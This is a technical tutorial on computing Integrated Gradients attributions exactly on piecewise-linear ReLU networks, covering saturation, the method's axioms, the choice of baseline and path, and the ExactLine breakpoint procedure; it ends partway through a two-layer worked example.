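# Computing Integrated Gradients exactly on piecewise-linear networks, and what gradient-based explanations cannot show

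## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network. It compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to networks that recognise objects, grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, translate text and screen molecules. IG also revealed a flaw in a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The network counted the name "charles" as evidence that a question called for a yes-or-no answer.

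Such a method produces an attribution, which splits one output into a list of numbers, one per feature, that give each feature's contribution. Attributions are only one kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that explanations can also be examples, rules or counterfactuals.

### Gradients and saliency maps

Integrated Gradients treats a network as a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score. For example, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a list of 30,000 numbers, three per pixel. A classifier returns one score for each class, but an attribution concerns only one of them, so F is the function that computes that score.

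The gradient of F at x is a list of n rates. The i-th, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Training a network already requires gradients, so existing software can compute all n rates with one forward and one backward pass through the layers.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed these rates as images. They started from a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. So they set each pixel's brightness to the absolute value of the gradient there, taking the largest of the three colour channels. The resulting saliency map is brightest where a small change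 would move the score most. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that taking the absolute value makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

An input's gradient also differs from its contribution to the output, because the gradient is a rate of change. Ancona and colleagues use a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) for every investor. For someone who put 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for 100. The gradient correctly identifies the second investment as the one where an extra unit of money would add the most, but most of this person's capital came from the first.

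Multiplying each rate by the value of its feature gives that second list, a method called gradient times input. It is exact on the investment model. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just a Black Box* that on a deep network it is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate follows the tangent at x back to zero and takes the difference, so its accuracy depends on how well the tangent fits the function far from x.

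### Saturation

It can fit very badly. The standard example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, needs one feature and one ReLU. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the unit that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The function is

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

with baseline 0 and input 2.

| x | ReLU(1 − x) | F(x) | gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
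| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined (the bend) |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x is the only feature and changing it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This problem is called saturation. The output is already flat at x = 2, so the gradient there does not reflect the earlier rise.

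Shrikumar and colleagues give a version with two features, both equal to −1. The output there is 0.1, compared with 0.5 when both features are 0. The output is lower because the ReLU between input and output has switched off, which also makes both gradients zero at (−1, −1). Gradient times input also failed on a network they had trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they plot, the gradient-based scores missed GATA.

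### Averaging the gradient along a path

IG replaces the gradient at the end point by the average gradient on the way there. It needs a baseline x′, which for images is often a black picture (a choice that affects the result), and a path from the baseline to the input. The path is the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The attribution to feature i is then

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

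The first factor is how much the feature changed. The integral is the average rate at which the output responded to that feature along the path.

For the saturating function, the path is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 while x is below 1, which means α is below 0.5, and 0 after that. Its average along the path is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output.

When a function has more than one feature, IG also divides the change in output among them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The path runs through the points (α, 3α), where the first coordinate is always the smaller, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout. IG therefore credits 1 × 1 = 1 to the first feature and 3 × 0 = 0 to the second. They compare this with the Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which switches the features from baseline value to input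 value one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. That method gives each feature one half, since whichever feature switches last produces the entire rise. Both attributions add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

### The properties claimed for it

They argue for IG from its properties rather than from experiments. They write that no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the perturbed data, the model and the attribution method. So they listed properties that any attribution method should satisfy, and claimed the following for IG.

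- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they account for the whole change in the output with nothing left over.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. (A companion property gives zero to any feature on which F does not depend at all.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, whatever their internal design.
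- Linearity: if F is a weighted sum of two other networks, aF₁ + bF₂, then its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

Completeness follows from the chain rule in two lines. Write γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) for the point on the path.

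d/dα F(γ(α)) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α))

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ d/dα F(γ(α)) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

Implementation invariance holds because the formula depends on F only through its gradient, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear. Sundararajan and colleagues present sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) adds that this inference works for IG but not for attribution methods in general. Each IG attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any feature that did not change, so when only one feature changes, it receives the entire difference in output. A method without such a factor could satisfy completeness and still assign credit to a feature that did not change.

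The 2017 paper also generalised IG to path methods, which integrate the gradient along any route from baseline to input. It claimed that only path methods have completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the companion form of sensitivity. The supporting theorem came from the economics of cost sharing, where serving more demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a network's output can fall as its inputs increase. Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim as they formalised it, and repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may receive a negative attribution if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. They also cite Lerma and Lucas (2021) for the observation that other single paths, less simple than the straight line, satisfy all the listed properties. IG therefore has the five properties, but is not the only method that does.

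The derivation of completeness requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show how this can fail. For F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where neither partial derivative exists, so IG is undefined.

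### Why the gradient is constant in pieces

Creases like that one are where ReLU networks do all their bending. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

F(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + b) + c.

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant from b (its bias) and passes the result through a ReLU. The vector v then weights the hidden units, and c is a final constant. At any particular x, each ReLU is either on or off. A unit that is on multiplies its incoming value by 1, and a unit that is off multiplies it by 0. As long as the same units stay on, one can therefore replace the ReLU by a matrix D with those ones and zeros on its diagonal:

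F(x) = v · D(Wx + b) + c = (vᵀDW)x + (vᵀDb + c).

The remaining expression is a linear function plus a constant. Its gradient, vᵀDW, does not contain x, so it stays the same until x moves far enough to switch some unit on or off.

The same argument applies to later layers, because once the first layer's on/off pattern is fixed, the values arriving at the second layer are again linear in x plus a constant. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves by induction that the network divides its input space into convex polytopes (flat-sided cells without dents) and that the on/off pattern is constant within each cell. A linear region is a region of input space on which the output is one linear function plus a constant, and a network is piecewise-linear if its input space divides into finitely many of them. The function min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for example, has two linear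 regions, one on each side of the diagonal, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A single linear region can contain several on/off patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) notes that when an entire layer is off, many different patterns in the earlier layers give the same function. This does not change the IG result, because an extra boundary between patterns only splits a stretch of constant gradient in two.

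The saturation in the example above, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), comes from the bias inside the ReLU, which puts a bend between 0 and 2. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that if no layer of a ReLU network has a bias, gradient times input equals IG with a zero baseline. In such a network, scaling the input by a positive number scales every value inside the network by the same number, so no unit switches and the gradient is constant between zero and the input.

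When a network has biases, the straight path from baseline to input generally passes through several linear regions. The path crosses from one region to the next at values of α called breakpoints, which divide it into segments. The gradient is constant on each segment, so the integral in the IG formula is a finite sum of each segment's gradient times its length in α. The one-feature example has a breakpoint at α = 0.5, and the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.

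### From sampling to exact values

Sundararajan and colleagues originally approximated IG by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the path, which works for any network with gradients and requires no knowledge of the regions. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation network because it is highly nonlinear. On the one-feature function, five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 give the gradients 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and hence an attribution of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The true value is 1, and the error arises because the breakpoint lies between two sampled points. Sampling is still common. For example, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) gives a sum of this kind as the practical form of IG.

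Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute IG exactly on piecewise-linear networks. They first locate every breakpoint on the line from baseline to input. The gradient is constant between consecutive breakpoints, so they compute it once per segment, at the midpoint.

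## Choosing the output, the baseline and the path

Locating the breakpoints removes the sampling error from IG, but one must still choose a function F, a baseline x′ and a path from baseline to input. Different choices give different attributions, even when each is computed exactly. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them along with the result.

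### Probabilities, logits and differences of logits

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class A,

p_A = exp(z_A) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Either quantity can serve as F. Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, while Sarpong and Commey take the logit.

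A logit is a problematic output to explain because the probabilities do not determine it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g and, since IG is linear, its attributions change by the IG attributions of g.

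In this example, two classes have logits z_A = 2x₁ and z_B = x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). We add g(x) = 5x₂ − 2x₁ to both logits.

| Output explained | Attributions before | Attributions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z_A | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| z_B | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| z_A − z_B | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Both networks give the same probabilities for every input. In the first, x₁ receives all the credit for the class A logit, and in the second, x₂ does. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because it covers networks with equal outputs and these two have different logits. Exact arithmetic does not remove this difference either, since all the numbers in the table are already exact.

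It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that logit gradients could be arbitrary but look highly structured in practice. They propose an explanation based on reading the logits as unnormalised log-densities, which describe how typical an image is of each class. In their experiments, the gradients became more structured when training brought this implicit density closer to the real data, and less structured when training moved it further away. If they are right, a logit's gradient partly reflects what makes an image typical of its class, which may differ from what separates the class from others.

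Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for using probabilities with IG. Differentiating the softmax and collecting terms gives

∂p_A/∂xᵢ = p_A Σₖ pₖ (∂z_A/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ).

A feature that raises every logit at the same rate therefore has no effect on the probability. They also note that, for a correctly classified input, the gradient of the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but on the logits of all classes. They are usually wary of probabilities because the gradient vanishes when the network is confident. This is less of a problem for IG because it also uses gradients from points where the network is not yet confident.

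By the formula, the probability's gradient is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a corresponding result for Grad-CAM, a method that builds heatmaps from gradients at an internal layer. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also describes back-propagation from a probability as a weighted contrast. With two classes, the sum reduces to p_A p_B times the gradient of z_A − z_B. The weight p_A p_B is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and about 0.01 when p_A is 0.99. Most of the credit in IG on a probability therefore comes from the part of the path where the network is undecided. A rise in p_A from 0.99 to 0.9999 contributes little to the attributions, although it adds about as much to z_A − z_B as the rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

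Experiments do not clearly favour probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, and that explaining logits also improved localisation. This does not contradict Lerma and Lucas outright, because they argue from the loss, while the benchmark result concerns how well the methods find the relevant part of an image. Using probabilities also means that the sum over segments no longer gives exact values, because the softmax is curved.

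Using the difference of two logits avoids both problems. The added g cancels, as the last row of the table shows, and the difference of two piecewise-linear functions is also piecewise linear. However, the user must choose the second class, and the explanation applies only to the comparison between those two classes.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, show how much the choice of second class affects the attributions. They applied IG to logit differences in a ResNet50 image classifier. Their features were ten visual concepts per class, extracted automatically from the network's activations. For beagle against English foxhound, a pair the network often confuses, one concept that ranked high for beagles in general contributed little to the difference. Another strongly favoured the foxhound, although it was extracted for beagles. Splitting the attributions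 by logit explained these results by showing that several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the same concepts favoured the beagle.

With many classes, there may be no obvious rival. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) instead subtracts the mean, maximum or log-sum-exp (a smooth version of the maximum) of all the other logits. Adding g to every logit raises each of these by g, so g cancels. The mean and the maximum keep the output piecewise-linear, but the log-sum-exp makes it curved. The maximum also adds a breakpoint wherever a different class becomes the strongest rival.

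### What the baseline leaves out

A feature equal to its baseline value receives zero attribution, whatever the network does with it, because IG multiplies by the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, IG cannot credit black pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal receive no credit. It also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar receives an attribution of 0, even though the reading would be fatal.

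One can defend the zero attribution because the baseline is intended to represent the absence of signal, and an absent feature should receive no credit. This defence works where black means that nothing is there, which is not true of a killer whale's black skin. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions roughly add up to the score itself. They warn that a low score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can produce a baseline with a score of zero for the class, and the attributions may then contain artefacts of that change. For text they use a vector of zeros because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, although the zero vector corresponds to no actual word.

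The choice of baseline also depends on which input values represent absence. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the first layer's biases, so that it gave each shifted image the same output as the first network gave the original. IG produced different attributions for the two networks when the baseline was a vector of zeros, but the same attributions when it was a black image.

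This is because 0 means black in the first encoding and white in the second. A white pen stroke has the value 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, so the zero baseline gives it no attribution in the second. Shifting the baseline along with the input leaves both the difference x − x′ and the attributions unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant. Their black baseline was a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it did not include the pattern, and the pattern appeared in the attributions. They regard this as evidence that IG fails a requirement they call input invariance. The rule for choosing the baseline is at least as much at fault, since adding the same pattern to the baseline would have restored the original result.

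Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images. The table also includes the data mean, which Sarpong and Commey list as a common baseline.

| Baseline | Idea of a missing pixel | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One colour, such as black | A fixed value | Pixels of that colour receive zero |
| Mean of the data | A typical value | Pixels at the mean receive zero |
| Farthest valid image from the input | A value as different as possible | Contains much information about the input |
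| Blurred input | A value without fine detail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | A random value | Pixels that happen to match the noise receive little |
| Many training images, averaging the attributions | An unknown value from real data | Requires more computation |

Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Take F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) again, with input 2, and suppose the data contain only 0 and 2. The mean baseline is 1, where the output has reached its maximum, so the attribution is F(2) − F(1) = 0. The attribution is 1 with baseline 0 and 0 with baseline 2, so the average attribution is 0.5.

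Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call the averaged version expected gradients. It draws a baseline x′ from the training data and a position α between 0 and 1, and averages over both:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))].

The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel can now receive credit, because most training images have another value there. Erion and colleagues used the attributions during training, so they sampled the baseline and the position on the path together to avoid computing a full integral for each baseline. One could instead compute exact IG with each of, say, 100 training images as the baseline and average the results. The average would be exact for those 100 baselines, but still an estimate for the distribution they came from.

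Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how the output responded when they kept or removed the features an attribution ranked highly. Expected gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of them, and a test on the number of wins gave p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the margins were small. On one measure, for example, expected gradients scored 3.731, IG 3.667 and plain gradients 0.096. Because the 18 measures share the same data and model, they are not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The comparison supports a small advantage for expected gradients on that data. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background in images.

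Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by replacing the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and measuring how far the score fell. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did better than most others, but the blurred baseline matched them when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The test may therefore favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way it does. The paper does not name a best baseline.

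### The straight path and Shapley values

With F and x′ fixed, how credit is divided among the features still depends on the path. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gave (1, 0). The Shapley-Shubik method computes a Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, by averaging over the orders in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values, and this example has two such orders.

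- If x₁ switches first, the route is (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 3). The output stays at 0 on the first leg and rises to 1 on the second, so x₂ receives all the credit.
- If x₂ switches first, the route is (0, 0), (0, 3), (1, 3). The output again rises only on the second leg, so x₁ receives all the credit.

The average is (0.5, 0.5). At (1, 3), a small change in x₂ has no effect, so x₁ limits the output, and IG credits it alone. But resetting either feature to 0 brings the output back to 0, so both are necessary, and the Shapley value divides the credit equally. IG gives all the credit to whichever coordinate is smaller, so its answer is still (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) but becomes (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99).

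On a large input, Shapley values take far more computation than sampled IG. A 100 by 100 pixel image, with each pixel as a feature, has 10,000! possible feature orders, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. Shapley values also need a definition of an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the feature with reference values and averaging over the values it takes in the data given the features that are present. These definitions agree only when the features are independent, so a pixel does not have a single Shapley value either.

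### Whether the axioms single out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. In their proof, they take a non-straight path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) and find a stretch where one coordinate is ahead of another. They then construct a function that is symmetric in the two features but changes only on that stretch. The path gives the two features unequal credit, which violates symmetry. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, also preserves symmetry.

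The proof leaves a gap even for single paths. Symmetry restricts the path only between features with equal input values and equal baseline values, so it does not apply to x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3). With baseline 0 and non-negative inputs, a method could move each feature along xᵢα^xᵢ instead of xᵢα. Features with equal values would still move together, so the method would preserve symmetry, and because it integrates gradients along a fixed path, it would keep completeness and the other listed properties. Its path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) is (α, 3α³). Along this path, x₂ is the smaller coordinate until α = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and x₁ is smaller after that. The attributions for min(x₁, x₂) are about (0.42, 0.58), so x₂ now receives more credit than x₁. Lerma and Lucas observed this kind of alternative path in 2021.

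Researchers responded by looking for stronger axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms, and for each set, IG is the only method within a class of attribution methods that satisfies it. An extra axiom can decide between methods. For example, let F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the same baseline and input, so that the output rises from 0 to 3. IG gives (0.75, 2.25), in proportion to the changes of 1 and 3. The Shapley value averages the credits from the two orders of changing the features, (0, 3) and (1, 2), to give (0.5, 2.5). An axiom requiring features that act only through their sum to share credit in proportion to their changes would admit IG and rule out the Shapley value.

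Larger sets of axioms can single out the straight-line path, which partly settles the dispute. But someone who rejects one of the added axioms has no reason to accept that conclusion, and no experiment on a network will show whether credit ought to be proportional.

### Points on the path that resemble no real data

The midpoint of the path from a black baseline to a photograph is the photograph at half brightness. If the baseline is another photograph, the midpoint is the two pictures superimposed. Training did not include such inputs, so it did little to constrain the network's gradients there, but IG counts those gradients like any others. Networks that agree on all real data can therefore receive different attributions.

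Most of the attribution can even come from the unfamiliar points. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along the path from baseline to photograph. The score of the correct class rose at small values of α and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from very dim images. Calculating the integral exactly does not make the gradients at those images more relevant to the photograph.

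Other paths are meant to avoid the problem. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) uses a path that depends on the network F. The straight path changes all pixels in equal proportion, whereas Guided IG changes the least important ones first, which left less noise outside the object in the paper's example of a flower pot. Guided IG still integrates a gradient from baseline to input, so completeness holds. However, the proof of linearity no longer applies, because it uses the same path for every network.

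The evidence that these paths improve on the straight one is mixed. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared them on six image networks, using a black baseline and 200 steps. One test inserts pixels in order of their attribution and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. On that test, Guided IG beat plain IG on two networks and lost on four. On a second test, which removes pixels, it lost on all six. Blur IG beat plain IG on three of the six networks in each test. Myana and colleagues were promoting their own method, but they had no evident reason to favour plain IG over Guided IG or Blur IG. They also report that both alternatives need substantially more computation per step, because Blur IG has to blur the image each time and Guided IG has to construct its path one step at a time.

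Integrated Gradients can be computed exactly along a curved path if we can find where the path crosses the boundaries between linear regions. Inside one region the gradient is constant, so a feature's credit is its gradient times the change in the feature's value between entering and leaving the region, whatever curve the path follows. The crossings are harder to find on a general curve because the equation for each boundary is no longer linear in α, as it is on a straight line.

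More recent work uses a learned model of the data to choose the path. Sarpong and Commey list paths defined by a generative model, and Myana and colleagues mention a version of IG on learned manifolds, which are curved surfaces that approximate where real data lie. A generative network turns short codes into realistic images, so one can move between two codes and give the classifier the images generated along the way. The path can be a geodesic, the shortest route under a chosen measure of distance. The intermediate images then look more like real data if the generative network has learned the data well. But the attribution also depends on this second network, and if it cannot reproduce the input exactly, the path ends at a slightly different image.

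Another group of methods uses no hand-picked baseline and derives the path from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the prediction. These methods move the input towards the classifier's decision boundary and collect gradients on the way. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version satisfies completeness only approximately, and for the change in loss along the path. It does not prove sensitivity, because the end of the path generally differs from the input in many features at once. Implementation invariance holds only if both networks use the same random draws. The user must also choose how to balance coarse shapes and fine detail in the alterations. Scores on the insertion test differed by 19 to 36% between the best and worst balance, and the best balance depended on the network.

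## Computing the exact values on a ReLU network

Once we have chosen the output, the baseline and a straight path, the IG integral is a finite sum, and the main work is finding the breakpoints. Sotoudeh and Thakur's procedure for this, ExactLine, takes a piecewise-linear network and the two ends of a line in its input space. It returns a list of points that cut the line into segments, and the network is a linear function plus a constant on each segment.

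ExactLine has uses beyond attribution. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and varied only the distance to the other aircraft. They found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a range where the network otherwise advises "weak left". A plot made from sampled distances did not show it because the samples were too far apart.

The procedure goes through the network one layer at a time. It keeps a list of points on the line from the baseline to the input, starting with just those two endpoints, and computes each layer's values at every point on the list. It adds new points only at ReLU layers, wherever a unit switches on or off.

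### The rule for a single layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It turns a straight line into another straight line, so it cannot create a breakpoint. Fully connected and convolutional layers are linear in this sense. Batch normalisation, which rescales values by a mean and a standard deviation, is also linear once training is over, because the mean and standard deviation are then fixed and the rescaling only multiplies by one constant and adds another. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use this fact to analyse a network that detects false statements by language models.

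For a ReLU layer, let Q and R be the vectors of values that arrive at the layer from the two ends of the line. At a fraction α of the way from Q to R, unit i receives Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). The unit switches where this value is zero, which is at

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

A value that changes at a constant rate crosses zero at most once, so each unit adds at most one breakpoint. The formula gives the crossing on the infinite line through Q and R, and this crossing may lie outside the segment between them. The simplest solution is to apply the formula only if Qᵢ and Rᵢ have opposite signs, which also prevents a division by zero when Qᵢ = Rᵢ. The last step is to sort the values of α and delete duplicates.

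Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the rule with an invented network that assesses loan applicants from their age and their income in thousands of dollars. It has two outputs:

- approval score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)
- premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns 30 to the same person at age 30, earning 50. The input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at α = 1/3, so the approval score is zero until age 23 years and 4 months. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at α = 2/3, so the premium is zero from age 26 years and 8 months onwards.

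These breakpoints are enough to compute IG for the approval score, with the 20-year-old as the baseline. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first third of the line and (−1.7, 1) after that. Over the last two thirds, age rises by 6.67 and income by 13.33. Age therefore receives −1.7 × 6.67 = −11.33 and income receives 1 × 13.33 = 13.33. The two attributions add up to 2, the full rise in the score.

### Later layers

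After the first ReLU layer, the values no longer change at a constant rate along the whole line, so the formula above applies only within each segment between neighbouring breakpoints. No first-layer unit switches within a segment, so the values that reach the next ReLU layer change at a constant rate there. ExactLine treats each segment as a new line and looks for crossings inside it.

The formula then gives a fraction t of the segment, and we need the matching α on the original path. If the segment runs from α = a to α = b, the new breakpoint is at

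α = a + t(b − a).

This works because a linear function plus a constant preserves ratios along a line. A point 40% of the way from one input to another maps to a point 40% of the way between their outputs. We therefore don't have to invert the network to find which input produced a crossing.

The ratio is undefined when a segment has the same values at both ends, for example because every unit in the previous layer is off throughout. No unit in the later layers can switch on such a segment, so it does not need to be split. The sign test already handles this case, since equal values cannot have opposite signs.

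In pseudocode, with each point stored as a pair of α and its values at the current layer, the procedure is:

```
points = [(0, baseline), (1, input)]

for each layer:
    if the layer is linear:
        replace each (a, z) by (a, layer(z))

    if the layer is a ReLU layer:
        new = [first point]
        for each neighbouring pair (a, z), (b, w):
            T = { -z[i] / (w[i] - z[i])
                  for every i where z[i] and w[i]
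                  have opposite signs }
            for t in sorted(T):
                append (a + t*(b - a), z + t*(w - z)) to new
            append (b, w) to new
        points = new, with ReLU applied to all values
```

The values at a new point are interpolated as z + t(w − z), which is exact because the values change linearly between the two ends. Sotoudeh and Thakur's implementation stores the same pair for each point, along with the layer that introduced it. The number of points can grow with each ReLU layer, and this growth determines how much computation the method needs on large networks.

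### Adding up the segments

ExactLine returns the breakpoints but not the attributions. For those we need one gradient per segment. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the points on the list, as inputs to the network, with P₁ the baseline and Pₙ the input. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = Σₖ (Pₖ₊₁,ᵢ − Pₖ,ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ ((Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. (Sotoudeh and Thakur's printed sum runs to n, which is one segment too many.) The first factor is the change in the feature over the segment, and the second is the gradient at the segment's midpoint. Any other point inside the segment would give the same gradient.

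An ordinary backward pass computes this gradient. One can also write it as a product of matrices, as Fujikawa and Sato do for a network with L layers:

∇F = A_L D_{L−1} A_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ A₁.

Each A is the weight matrix of a linear layer, and each D is an on/off matrix like the one for a single hidden layer. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the gradient by determining which units are on.

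Fujikawa and Sato also derive the change in output as a finite sum. If the path has breakpoints τ₁, τ₂, … between τ₀ = 0 and τ_M = 1, and the gradient on the m-th segment is aₘ, then

F(x) − F(x′) = Σₘ (τₘ − τₘ₋₁) aₘ · (x − x′).

The gradient does not exist at the breakpoints themselves, but there are only finitely many of them, so they do not affect the integral. Splitting the dot product into its separate features gives the IG formula above. The segment sum therefore satisfies completeness exactly. (In their own experiments, Fujikawa and Sato sampled 1,000 points instead of locating the breakpoints.)

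### A worked example with two layers

The following network has two ReLU layers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁)

F = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1), so the path is (2α, α). The first linear layer gives the following values at the two ends.

| Value arriving at the unit | At α = 0 | At α = 1 | Breakpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/3 |
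| 1 − x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

Both values change sign, so the list now has four points. Next we apply the ReLUs and compute h₁ − h₂, the input to the final ReLU.

| α | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

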